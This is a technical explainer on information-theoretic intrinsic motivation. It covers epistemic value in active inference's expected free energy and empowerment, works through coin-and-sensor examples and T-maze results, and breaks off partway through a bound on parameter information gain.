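# Epistemic value in expected free energy and empowerment: rewarding learning about the world and rewarding influence over it

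## Agents, hidden states and measures of information

Epistemic value and empowerment are two quantities from information theory that an agent can pursue when nobody gives it a reward. Epistemic value measures how much an agent expects to learn from its future observations. It belongs to active inference, a theory with roots in neuroscience that treats perception and action as parts of one process that minimizes free energy (roughly, a measure of how badly a model fits what the agent observes). Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions could determine the future state of its surroundings. It grew out of work on adaptive systems and robots. An agent here can be a robot, a simulated creature in a grid world or a mathematical model of an animal.

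Both quantities are forms of intrinsic motivation. The term comes from psychology, where Ryan and Deci used it for activity that people engage in "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) adopts this definition for artificial agents, which need not feel any satisfaction. A formula scores each possible action based only on how the agent and its surroundings affect each other. This formula can stay the same when a designer changes the robot's body or puts it in another building. By contrast, an extrinsic reward requires a designer to decide what counts, such as food or points in a game, and how much. Biehl and colleagues also separated active inference into its components and found that empowerment can formally replace expected free energy, the score that active inference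 normally gives to each plan.

### The perception-action loop

An agent and its world form a loop. At each step the world is in some state s, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent performs an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a), and the new state produces an observation o′ with probability p(o′|s′). The agent adds the action and the observation to its memory, which then determines the next action or the probability of each action. Biehl and colleagues write this loop as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. No arrow runs from the hidden state to the action, because the agent has access to the state only through its observations. In this model a noisy motor is part of the world, because the agent knows the command it sent but has to infer how the motor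 responded.

A coin under a cup is a simple enough example to calculate with. The state is which side of the coin faces up. The agent can turn the coin over or leave it alone. A sensor inside the cup shows "heads" or "tails" and is wrong one time in ten.

The agent plans using a generative model, which is its own probabilistic model of how actions change states and how states produce observations. The model has the same structure as the loop, but its probabilities (written q to distinguish them from the true p) may be wrong. In this field, an agent's beliefs are probability distributions in such a model.

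The agent can be uncertain about the present state, such as whether the coin is heads or tails, and about the rules by which the world works. For example, it may not know that the sensor errs one time in ten. That error rate is a parameter, and θ stands for all such parameters together. States change from step to step while parameters stay fixed, so evidence about θ accumulates over the agent's lifetime. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, accordingly distinguish seeking information about states from seeking information about parameters.

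The remaining uncertainty is about which action the agent will take, and the agent can resolve it by deciding, without needing an observation. In the model of Biehl and colleagues, nothing else influences the action, and the agent does not model its own decision process. It sets the probabilities of its future actions, either by fixing them to particular values or by choosing the distribution that maximizes some measure. A sequence of actions under consideration is called a policy, written π.

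### From entropy to mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, was concerned with reproducing a message at the far end of a noisy line. The measures he developed for that purpose carry over to the loop with hardly any change. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes, begins from single events: learning that an event of probability p has happened yields log₂(1/p) bits. The less probable the event, the more bits. Entropy is the average of this over everything a variable X might turn out to be:

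H(X) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. With a fixed number of possible values, entropy is highest when all are equally probable. Scarlett stresses that entropy does not measure importance. A bit about a coin counts as much as a bit about a predator, and the same is true for a motivation defined purely in bits.

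Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains in X, on average, after one has learned Y:

H(X|Y) = Σ_y p(y) H(X|Y=y)

Suppose the coin under the cup is fair. After reading the sensor, the agent is 90 per cent sure of the face, whichever face the sensor shows, so its remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions f and g over the same values:

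D(f‖g) = Σₓ f(x) log₂ (f(x)/g(x))

The divergence D(f‖g) is zero when f and g are identical and positive otherwise. D(f‖g) and D(g‖f) generally differ, so the divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. In accounts of learning, g is usually the agent's belief before an observation and f the belief after it, so the divergence measures how much the observation changed the agent's belief.

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. There are two ways to write it as a difference of entropies:

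I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information also equals the divergence D(p(x,y)‖p(x)p(y)), which measures how far X and Y are from being independent, so it is never negative. For the fair coin and its sensor, it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The two differences are easy to prove equal, which is a little surprising because they describe different things. With the hidden state S and the observation O for X and Y, H(S) − H(S|O) is the agent's uncertainty about the world before looking, minus what is left after looking. H(O) − H(O|S) is the unpredictability of the observation, minus the part due to sensor noise. With the action A and the next state S′, H(S′) − H(S′|A) is the variety of possible next states, minus the variety that the action does not account for, while H(A) − H(A|S′) measures how well someone could work out the action from its result.

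A single observation can leave an agent less certain than before. For example, if the coin lies heads up with probability 0.9 and the sensor is the same, the agent starts out fairly confident of heads, with an entropy of 0.469 bits. If the sensor then shows tails, the evidence exactly cancels the prior belief, and the agent considers heads and tails equally likely, with an entropy of 1 bit.

| Sensor shows | Probability | Belief in heads afterwards | Fall in entropy (bits) | Divergence of new belief from old (bits) |
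|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.374 | 0.096 |
| Tails | 0.18 | 0.500 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
| Average | | | 0.211 | 0.211 |

The last two columns differ on every row except the average. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, state the general result that the expected fall in entropy and the expected divergence of the new belief from the old both equal the mutual information. They add that this equality is peculiar to Shannon's measures and fails in general for generalizations such as Rényi's. Because of the equality, one author can describe curiosity as a wish to be less uncertain, another can describe it as a wish to be surprised into changing one's beliefs, and both can arrive at the same formula. Their measures still give different values for a single observation, such as the sensor showing tails.

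Conditional mutual information is mutual information between two variables when a third is already known, averaged over the values of the third:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Knowing a third variable can lower or raise the mutual information between two others. The standard example of a rise, which appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, combines two independent fair coins by a rule that gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The cup example works the same way. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent is equally likely to turn it over or leave it. Someone who sees only the final face learns nothing about what the agent did, because heads could be heads left alone or tails turned over, so I(A;S′) = 0. Someone who also knows the starting face can tell exactly what the agent did, so I(A;S′|S) = 1 bit. The action has the same physical effect in both cases, but whether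 that effect shows up as mutual information depends on what else is known.

The chain rule says how the information from several sources adds up:

I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X)

By the chain rule, the information X and Y together give about Z is the information X gives about Z plus the information Y adds once X is known. Either variable can be taken first, which changes how the total is divided but not the total itself. In the cup example, the starting face S and the action A together determine the final face S′, which is 1 bit. Taking the starting face first gives I(S;S′) = 0 and I(A;S′|S) = 1. The other order gives I(A;S′) = 0 and I(S;S′|A) = 1. The same rule can separate what an observation reveals about parameters from what it reveals about states without counting any information twice.

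If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). This is the data processing inequality, and it follows from expanding I(X;Y,Z) in both orders. One order gives I(X;Y), because Z adds nothing about X once Y is known. The other gives I(X;Z) plus a term that cannot be negative. In the loop, an action affects the observation only through the state, so the observation can never carry more information about the action than the state does. For example, if an agent knows the starting face and turns the coin over with probability 1/2, the coin's new state carries 1 bit of information about the action, but the sensor reading carries only 0.531 bits.

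### Where the two quantities come from

Epistemic value has an older origin than empowerment. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's theory to statistics to measure how much an experiment should be expected to teach. He was concerned with experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". As Ebrahimi and colleagues describe his scheme, the unknown parameter is the transmitted signal and the data are the output of a noisy channel. The value of the experiment is the mutual information between the parameter and the data, which depends on what the experimenter believed beforehand.

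Nearly sixty years later, Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*, gave an agent a reason to run such experiments on its own surroundings. They split the value of a policy into extrinsic value, which reflects the agent's preferences about outcomes, and epistemic value, the information it expects to gain. On their account, epistemic value drives behaviour until there is nothing left to learn, and then preferences drive it. *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* explicitly equates epistemic value with the mutual information between hidden states and observations. Sajid and colleagues connect active inference back to Lindley's work by showing that, without preferences in expected free energy, it reduces to choosing the most informative experiment.

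In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single utility function to replace the ones designers had to make for every system and task. They argued that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all give an agent more options. Players of the board game Othello already had a crude version of this idea in "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, which good players try to keep high. But counting actions is not enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore measured empowerment in bits, as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses. This capacity is the largest mutual information between the two that any distribution over the agent's actions could achieve. It is zero for an agent with no control over what it senses.

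Empowerment measures the influence an agent could have. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining the agent's body without its controller and asking what that body could do. Empowerment therefore depends on the agent's body and situation, whatever the agent goes on to do, whereas epistemic value is defined for a particular policy.

Both quantities are mutual informations, measured here in bits. In the simplest case, epistemic value is I(S;O|π), with the policy fixed and the state unknown. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A;S′) over the ways of choosing A, with the starting situation fixed and the action unknown. Two agents at the cup show how much these quantities can differ. One can read the sensor but cannot touch the fair coin, so it has 0.531 bits to gain by looking and an empowerment of zero. The other sees the coin perfectly and can turn it at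 will, so its empowerment is 1 bit and, for any given plan, it has nothing to learn. Most agents are partly ignorant and partly in control, and for them it is much less obvious what each quantity rewards, or whether one might be a special case of the other.

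## Expected learning about hidden states

Active inference gives each policy a single score, its expected free energy, and the agent favours policies with low scores. The score mixes what the agent wants with what it expects to find out. For one future time step it is

G(π) = E[log₂ q(s|π) − log₂ p̃(o,s)]

where E[·] is the average over the states and observations that the agent predicts under the policy π. The distribution q(s|π) is the agent's prediction of the state before it sees the next observation. The other distribution, p̃(o,s), is a version of the model biased towards what the agent wants, so that preferred outcomes have a high probability in it. Active inference thus expresses preferences as probabilities. For a policy of several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps. It then picks each policy with a probability proportional to 2 to the power −G(π), adjusted for any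 habits. Most authors use natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.

### Two ways to split the score

The better-known split separates preferences from learning. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, derive it by writing the biased model as p̃(o)p̃(s|o), the preferred observations times the states inferred from them:

G(π) = E[log₂ q(s|π) − log₂ p̃(o) − log₂ p̃(s|o)]

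They then replace p̃(s|o) with q(s|o,π), the belief that the agent itself would reach after observing o:

G(π) ≈ −E[log₂ p̃(o)] − E[log₂ q(s|o,π) − log₂ q(s|π)]

The first term is small when the agent expects observations it prefers. The second is the average divergence of the agent's new belief from its old one, which is the mutual information between state and observation. So

G(π) ≈ −E[log₂ p̃(o)] − I(S;O|π)

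and a policy improves its score by promising preferred observations or by promising information about the hidden state. I(S;O|π) is the state information gain, which some authors call salience.

The familiar formula is an approximation because it replaces the biased model's posterior, p̃(s|o), with the agent's own, q(s|o,π). Without this replacement, the formula has an additional term, the average divergence D(q(s|o,π)‖p̃(s|o)), which is never negative. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) shows that the familiar formula is therefore a lower bound on the score as defined. The two are equal only if the posteriors match. Because the agent's posterior depends on the policy, a single fixed p̃(s|o) cannot in general match it for every policy.

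The other split follows from Bayes' rule, by which q(s|o,π)/q(s|π) = q(o|s)/q(o|π). Taking logarithms and averaging gives

I(S;O|π) = H(O|π) − H(O|S,π)

and substituting this into the previous result gives

G(π) ≈ −E[log₂ p̃(o)] − H(O|π) + H(O|S,π) = D(q(o|π)‖p̃(o)) + H(O|S,π)

The divergence is the risk, which measures how far the agent's predicted observations are from its preferred ones. H(O|S,π) is the ambiguity, which measures how uncertain the agent would still be about the observation if it knew the state.

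Some authors attach preferences to states instead, writing the biased model as q(o|s)p̃(s). The definition then splits exactly into D(q(s|π)‖p̃(s)) plus the same ambiguity term. To compare the versions, suppose the coin under the cup is fair, the sensor is right nine times in ten, and the agent wants the sensor to show heads 80 per cent of the time. That preference is equivalent to wanting the coin to lie heads up with probability 0.875.

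| Split | Terms (bits) | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences and information gain | 1.322 − 0.531 | 0.791 |
| Risk over observations and ambiguity | 0.322 + 0.469 | 0.791 |
| Risk over states and ambiguity | 0.596 + 0.469 | 1.065 |

The gap of 0.274 bits is the term that the approximation drops. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues prove that the version with risk over states is never lower than the other, as long as the biased model uses the agent's own model of the sensor. They also show that some preferences about observations have no counterpart in preferences about states. Suppose the sensor is right only 60 per cent of the time and the agent wants it to show heads 80 per cent of the time. Even with a coin glued heads up, the sensor would show heads only 60 per cent of the time, and solving for the preferred state gives heads a "probability"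 of 2 and tails −1. An agent programmed with one version therefore may not behave like an agent programmed with the other.

### What counts as learning

The gain, H(O|π) − H(O|S,π), is large only when the agent is unsure what it will observe and this uncertainty comes from not knowing the hidden state.

Suppose someone has looked under the cup and written the result on a card, and such cards are right 90 per cent of the time. For an agent that considers both faces equally likely, reading the card has the same epistemic value as reading the sensor, 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a binary outcome with probabilities p and 1 − p.

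Once the agent has read the card, a second look has no epistemic value. The agent knows what it will see, so H(O|π) is zero, and the expected information gain cannot exceed H(O|π). The agent is still only 90 per cent sure of the coin, so a new card from a second person, who makes mistakes independently, would add an expected 0.211 bits. Epistemic value therefore rewards the agent for the uncertainty that the next observation is expected to remove, not for being uncertain or staying near things it is uncertain about.

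It is easy to slip from "the agent minimizes ambiguity" to "the agent seeks information", and the literature on active inference often puts the two side by side. They are different quantities:

| Coin | Sensor | H(O\|π) | Ambiguity | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be heads | Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known to be heads | Right 90% of the time | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Fair | Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
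| Fair | Right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Fair | Right 50% of the time | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that already knows the state and sees it clearly faces no ambiguity, but it learns nothing. Lower ambiguity means a larger gain only when H(O|π) stays the same, and in the risk-and-ambiguity split H(O|π) is part of the risk term. An agent that minimised only the ambiguity term would rate the first row as highly as the third. Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2021), in *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing*, found a case where this happens. To save computation during inference, they had the agent treat all its hidden variables as independent of one another. Its expected free energy then reduced to a preference for unambiguous states, whatever the outcome. They called this agent an "outcome-blind certainty seeker" and compared its behaviour to repetitive actions that are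 common in autism.

State information gain can be positive even when an agent sees the state directly. With O = S, the ambiguity H(O|S,π) is zero, so the gain equals H(S|π), the entropy of the state that the agent predicts. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, make this point when they explain why they leave the term out of their own agent. The agent sees the current state but is uncertain about the next one until it arrives, and the formula treats observing it as information gain. For example, if the agent watches a fair coin being tossed repeatedly, every toss is worth one bit, even the thousandth.

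The term therefore gives no credit for noise in the sensor, as the last row of the table shows, but full credit for noise in the world itself, provided that the agent can see the result. Other kinds of curious agents have a similar weakness, called the noisy-television problem, in which the agent keeps watching a screen of static because it can never predict the next frame. Empowerment subtracts the entropy due to noise in the world, averaged over actions, because the agent does not control it.

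### The T-maze

The standard demonstration of what the information term does for an agent is a maze with a cue. Sajid and colleagues simulated a mouse at the centre of a T-shaped maze, with cheese in either the left or the right arm and a cue in the lower arm that shows which. The mouse has two moves, and it cannot leave the left or right arm once it enters. The correct arm delivers cheese 98 per cent of the time. The mouse values finding the cheese at 6, the wrong arm at −6 (in natural-log units), and everything else at zero. It knows how the maze works, but it starts each trial believing that both arms are equally likely to hold the cheese, and it carries nothing over from earlier trials.

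Three versions of the mouse ran 50 trials each. The one that minimized expected free energy went to the cue and then to the cheese on every trial, and built up a high score. The one that maximized only information gain also went to the cue, but then stayed there or returned to the centre because it had nothing left to learn. The arms are informative too, since finding cheese or no cheese gives 1 − h(0.02) = 0.859 bits, compared with 1 bit from the cue.

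The mouse that maximized only expected utility was indifferent to the cue. On the first trial it waited at the centre and then chose the arm without cheese. Over the 50 trials, its first move was equally likely to be waiting or visiting the cue, and after waiting it could go anywhere.

That result depends on how the mouse plans, so it does not prove that utility alone is insufficient. Each policy in this simulation is a fixed sequence, such as "cue, then left". Before the trial, this policy has an expected utility of zero, because left is equally likely to be the correct arm or the wrong one. "Wait, then left" has the same value. A planner that could represent "go to the cue, then to whichever arm it indicates" would value that plan at 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76 and choose it for the cheese alone. The information term compensates for the fact that fixed sequences cannot make the choice of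 arm depend on the cue.

Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, repeated the comparison over 200 trials with a different planner, Q-MDP, which chooses actions as though all its uncertainty were about to disappear. The agent with expected free energy visited the cue and reached the rewarded arm in every trial, while Q-MDP reached the arm in 82 per cent of trials.

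The advantage disappeared in a second task with a longer detour. Kouw put the cue at the end of a dead-end corridor, away from two possible goals, and let the agent plan six steps ahead. The agent with expected free energy never visited the cue. It went straight to the nearest goal and was right 45 per cent of the time. This happened because its preferences gave reward a probability of 0.998 and gave "nothing yet" and "loss" 0.001 each. Waiting was therefore as bad as losing, and the gap between reward and no reward was about 10 bits, while the answer to a two-way question provides at most 1 bit. When Kouw changed the preferences so that a loss was worse than waiting, the same agent visited the cue on all 200 trials and reached the right goal on 199. How much such an agent seeks information depends heavily on the preference values its designer chooses.

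### Does free energy imply curiosity?

Many designs for curious agents add a bonus for information to some other objective. Active inference is supposed to do better, because its information term is meant to follow from a more basic principle. The principle concerns variational free energy, which measures how well a belief q(s) and a model p(o,s) fit an observation that the agent has already made:

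F = E[log₂ q(s) − log₂ p(o,s)]

Here the average is over q(s). F is never less than −log₂ p(o), the surprise of the observation under the model, and equals it when the belief is exactly right. According to the free energy principle, living things keep F low. The usual argument is that such a creature must also expect to keep F low in the future. Since it does not know its future observations, it has to average over them, and so minimizes expected free energy.

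Millidge and colleagues accept the premise and dispute the last step. They carry F into the future as directly as they can and call the result the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = E[log₂ q(s|o,π) − log₂ p̃(o,s)]

The only difference from G(π) is the first term. F compares the model with the belief that the agent holds after an observation, and FEF does the same. G(π) uses the belief from before the observation. That small change reverses the sign of the information term:

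FEF(π) = −E[log₂ p̃(o|s)] + I(S;O|π)

An agent that minimizes FEF tries to get what it wants while learning as little as possible. Similarly, in ordinary perception, F penalizes moving a belief far from where it started, which protects against reading too much into a single observation. Subtracting the definitions gives G(π) = FEF(π) − I(S;O|π), and Millidge and colleagues conclude that epistemic value is in expected free energy "by construction".

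They support this with an argument about bounds. FEF is never below the expected surprise −E[log₂ p̃(o)], so minimizing FEF brings it closer to the quantity that creatures must minimize under the principle. Expected free energy is below the expected surprise whenever the information gain exceeds the error in the agent's inference, and minimizing it can then widen the gap.

Whether FEF discourages learning depends on how preferences enter the model. It does when they take the form p̃(o|s), as in the formula above. If they concern only observations and the agent's inference is exact, FEF reduces to −E[log₂ p̃(o)], which neither rewards nor penalizes information gain. For the fair coin and the preference for heads from the first table, FEF is then 1.322 bits whether the sensor is perfect, noisy or broken. The weaker claim, that free energy carried into the future contains no reward for learning,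 holds in both cases and is enough to refute the usual argument.

Millidge and colleagues propose an alternative to expected free energy, though they do not object to its use. Their objective has what they consider a cleaner origin, the divergence D(q(o,s|π)‖p̃(o,s)) between the future an agent predicts and the one it wants. It contains the same information gain, plus a second term that favours noisy observations. The two terms sum to H(O|π), so with exact inference the whole objective is just the risk over observations. It therefore gives a broken sensor and a perfect one the same score when both show heads half the time, which seems a serious drawback to accept for a cleaner origin.

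Champion and colleagues summarize a reply from physics, in which Karl Friston and co-workers argued in 2023 that expected free energy does follow from the free energy principle for systems with almost no random fluctuations. States can then be inferred nearly perfectly from observations, risk over states equals risk over observations, and the different versions of the score coincide. Ambiguity is close to zero, so the derivation doesn't need it. Friston and co-workers keep it in applications so that an agent will seek out the unambiguous conditions that the theory describes. Champion and colleagues object that this leaves open the general case of noisy sensors, where an agent has most reason to look for better information. They find a justification in the literature for the version with risk over states, but none yet for the version with risk over observations, from which the information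 gain follows.

Kouw takes a different route and makes the demand for information explicit. Kouw starts, like Millidge and colleagues, from a proper free energy for the future and finds that the sensor noise cancels out of it, which leaves only preferences and habits. Kouw then adds a constraint. Averaged over the policies the agent might choose, the expected information must be at least the entropy of its preferences:

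E[I(S;O|π)] ≥ H(p̃(o))

(Kouw's version also counts information about unknown parameters.) The standard method for such problems attaches a weight w to the constraint, and the agent's policy then has the form

q(π) ∝ p(π) · 2^(E[log₂ p̃(o)] + w·I(S;O|π))

where p(π) stands for habits. With w = 1 this is exactly the policy of expected free energy. In the T-maze, the two sets of probabilities agreed to within 3 parts in 10¹⁶. In general, though, the agent calculates w. If its preferred policies already supply enough information, w is zero and it has no curiosity at all. If they fall short, w rises until the constraint holds. If no policy can supply enough, w would grow forever, and Kouw caps it at 1,000.

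In the task with the dead-end corridor, the constrained agent visited the cue on every trial and reached the right goal in 84 per cent of them, failing the rest mostly by dithering in the corridor. The agent was at the cap because the preferences were too spread out for any policy to meet the constraint. The result therefore shows what happens when information outweighs everything else, more than it shows that the constraint finds a sensible balance. The derivation makes expected free energy one member of a family and gives no special reason to choose w = 1. It also makes the wish for information a separate assumption about what the agent must achieve, which is roughly what Millidge and colleagues said it had always been.

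In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) concluded that the right form of epistemic value for agents built out of neural networks remains an open question. They tested such agents on a task with images of simple shapes. An agent that maximized reward solved the task, but an otherwise identical agent that minimized expected free energy appeared to choose "down" over and over. Its epistemic term favoured a close match between the state it predicted and the state it inferred after an observation, and repeating one action is a good way to achieve that. The term therefore worked against exploration, because a close match means that the observation taught the agent little.

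### Information as a stand-in for better planning

Wei asks how much reward an agent would earn if it used expected free energy to choose its actions, setting aside where the formula comes from. Wei compares this agent with the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the most reward possible given what the agent knows. That policy uses closed-loop planning, which takes into account that the agent will observe more later and can change its plan. An open-loop planner chooses actions as if no more observations were coming, even if it updates its beliefs when they arrive. The difference in expected reward between the two is the value of information, an idea Wei takes from Howard's 1966 work on decisions. In the T-maze, the expected reward is 5.76 with closed-loop planning and zero with open-loop planning.

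Standard expected free energy combines open-loop predictions of future states with an added term for information gain. Wei argues that this term approximates the value of information that open-loop prediction leaves out. Part of the support is a proof that looking ahead to the next observation can raise an open-loop planner's estimate of future reward by at most a constant times the square root of the information gain, so the estimate cannot rise when there is nothing to learn.

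The main theorem compares the reward that each planner loses relative to the optimal policy. With g for the average information gain per step under that policy,

loss of the open-loop planner ≤ A + B·g

loss with expected free energy ≤ A + B·g − K·g

A reflects how far the Bayes-optimal policy's choices fall short of optimal when judged by the open-loop planner's objective. The theorem assumes that they fall no further short when judged by expected free energy. B grows with the square of the planning horizon and with the size of the rewards, and K grows linearly with the horizon. The information term therefore lowers the upper bound on the loss.

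A lower ceiling on loss does not guarantee a lower loss, and the theorem needs strong assumptions. Preferences must be strong enough for the benefit of each observation to outweigh the information it uses up. The more restrictive assumption is that the expected information gain is at least 2 nats (2.9 bits) at every step, which requires at least eight possibilities to be open each time the agent acts. The T-maze has only one bit to find, so the theorem does not cover the best-known example of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Wei describes the assumptions as conservative and adds that in many tasks the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which all three planners do nearly the same thing. The account of what the information term replaces seems more secure than the bound.

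Newer versions of active inference replace open-loop planning. In "sophisticated" inference, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2021, the agent considers what it would believe after each possible observation and plans from there. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) compares the two schemes for agents that know how their actions change the world, infer states exactly and have infinitely sharp preferences. The standard scheme maximizes reward only when the agent plans one step ahead, while the sophisticated scheme does so over any finite number of steps.

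With preferences of ordinary strength, the better planner counts the value of information twice, because it already values information for the reward it will lead to and the epistemic term adds value for the same information. Wei shows that making the preferences λ times stronger reduces the relative weight of information to 1/λ, which plays the same role as Kouw's w. If λ is too small, the agent may neglect its task to keep gathering information. How large λ needs to be depends on the environment.

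## Expected learning about the rules of the world

Even the thousandth toss of a fair coin gives a watching agent one bit of state information gain, but by then the agent has almost nothing left to learn about the coin itself. The lasting thing to learn is the coin's bias, which is a parameter of the agent's model. Parameter information gain, which some authors call novelty, is the expected reduction in uncertainty about parameters from future observations:

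I(Θ;O|π) = H(O|π) − H(O|Θ,π)

Θ is the unknown parameters, treated as a random variable. H(O|π) measures how unpredictable the observation is for the agent, and H(O|Θ,π) measures how unpredictable it would be, on average, for an agent that knew the parameters. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe the difference between the two as the surprise that a model can explain away. Once an agent has learned that the static on a television is random, it learns nothing more about the parameters by watching.

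*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the two kinds of learning with tea. An agent can learn whether there is milk in the cup, which is a hidden state, or what milky tea tastes like, which is a parameter. It has to find out about the milk again with every new cup, but it needs to learn the taste only once.

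The coin under the cup works the same way if someone turns it over with probability 0.1 between looks. With a perfect sensor, every look after the first resolves h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the face, no matter how many looks came before. An agent that does not know this probability can also learn it from the looks, but that part of the gain fades as its estimate improves.

An agent that is curious about parameters can favour an option it would otherwise avoid as too noisy. Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated a rat that chooses between one arm of a maze with a small, certain reward and another with a large reward of unknown probability. If the rat knew that this probability was one half, the outcome would be noise, and the ambiguity term would count against the risky arm. If one half is only the average of the probabilities the rat considers possible, it makes the same prediction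 but can learn from the outcome. The simulated rat therefore favoured the risky arm at first.

### Learning by counting

An agent in a world with finitely many states and observations can store its beliefs about the rules as a table of counts. For each state, the agent records how often it has seen each observation there, on top of some small starting counts that express its prior belief. Such counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the unknown probabilities. With only two outcomes it is a Beta distribution. If the counts are n₁, …, n_K and add up to n, the agent predicts outcome i with probability nᵢ/n, and seeing that outcome adds 1 to nᵢ. The divergence of the new belief from the old is then

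Dᵢ = [ψ(nᵢ + 1) − ψ(n + 1) − ln(nᵢ/n)] / ln 2 bits

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function that is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Averaging Dᵢ over the outcomes, each with its probability nᵢ/n, gives the parameter information gain. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, used this average to plan exploration. For large counts it is approximately (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits, so doubling the number of observations halves the value of the next one.

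For a coin of unknown bias, a uniform prior corresponds to starting counts of one head and one tail. The agent predicts heads with probability 1/2, so the entropy of the first toss is 1 bit. If the agent knew the bias θ, the entropy would be h(θ), which averages 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.721 bits over the uniform prior. The first toss is therefore expected to provide 1 − 0.721 = 0.279 bits of information about the bias.

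| Tosses so far | Entropy of next toss (bits) | Part due to chance (bits) | Parameter information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| 1 head | 0.918 | 0.721 | 0.197 |
| 10 heads, 10 tails | 1 | 0.968 | 0.032 |
| 20 heads | 0.267 | 0.239 | 0.028 |
| 500 heads, 500 tails | 1 | 0.999 | 0.0007 |

The agent predicts the next toss equally badly in the first, third and last rows, but it has 400 times more to learn from the first toss than from the 1,001st. The gain from the next toss is nearly the same after twenty heads in a row as after ten heads and ten tails, because it depends mostly on how many tosses the agent has seen.

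Because the term depends on counts, it is related to a simpler idea in reinforcement learning, a bonus for visiting places an agent has rarely visited. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2016 result that lets such bonuses be interpreted as information gain.

### Adding the two gains together

When an agent is unsure of both states and parameters, its epistemic value is the information that an observation gives about the pair, I(S,Θ;O|π). The chain rule splits this in two ways:

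I(S,Θ;O|π) = I(Θ;O|π) + I(S;O|Θ,π) = I(S;O|π) + I(Θ;O|S,π)

Kouw uses the first split, and the equations in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) correspond to the second. The choice doesn't change the total information, but it can completely change how that total is divided between the state and the parameter. Suppose the coin under the cup is fair and the sensor is right with an unknown probability, uniform between 0 and 1. A single reading then gives 0.279 bits about the coin and the sensor together. All of it counts as information about the state under Kouw's split and about the parameter under the other.

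Adding I(S;O|π) and I(Θ;O|π) gives the wrong total. Here both terms are zero, because the reading alone reveals neither the face nor the quality of the sensor. The sum therefore leaves out what the reading does reveal, which is how the two are related. For a toss in plain view, with the result as the state, the sum is 1.279 bits, which is too large because the observation's entropy is only 1 bit.

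The unknown rules may concern the sensor or how actions change the world. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) includes a separate novelty term for each, as does Waldeck's *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026). Waldeck's term for actions measures how much an agent would expect to learn about their effects if it observed the next state directly. By the data processing inequality, an agent with a noisy sensor can expect to learn at most that much.

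Waldeck also points out that a common shortcut removes this curiosity. To keep the counts easy to update, many programs treat beliefs about parameters as independent of beliefs about states and observations. If a program makes the same assumption while planning, no imagined observation can change its imagined beliefs about parameters, so every plan has a novelty of zero. Waldeck's solution gives each step of the plan its own copy of the current counts. In two grid tasks where an agent could find the safe route only by learning the rules, this planner reached the goal in every episode, while planners without the novelty terms stopped improving or took the risky route. However, imagined visits do not use up novelty, so a plan that returns to the same spot three times gets full credit each time. Planning again after every real step limits this overcounting.

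### Why the reward runs out

Parameters stay fixed, which limits how much an agent can expect to learn about them. Applying the chain rule to a series of T observations gives

I(Θ;O₁,…,O_T|π) = I(Θ;O₁|π) + I(Θ;O₂|O₁,π) + … + I(Θ;O_T|O₁,…,O_{T−1},π)

The left side is also H(Θ) − H(Θ|O₁,…,O_T,π), because choosing a policy reveals nothing about the rules. If Θ can take only separate values, such as the items on a list of possible rules, its remaining entropy cannot be negative. Therefore

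I(Θ;O₁,…,O_T|π) ≤ H(Θ)

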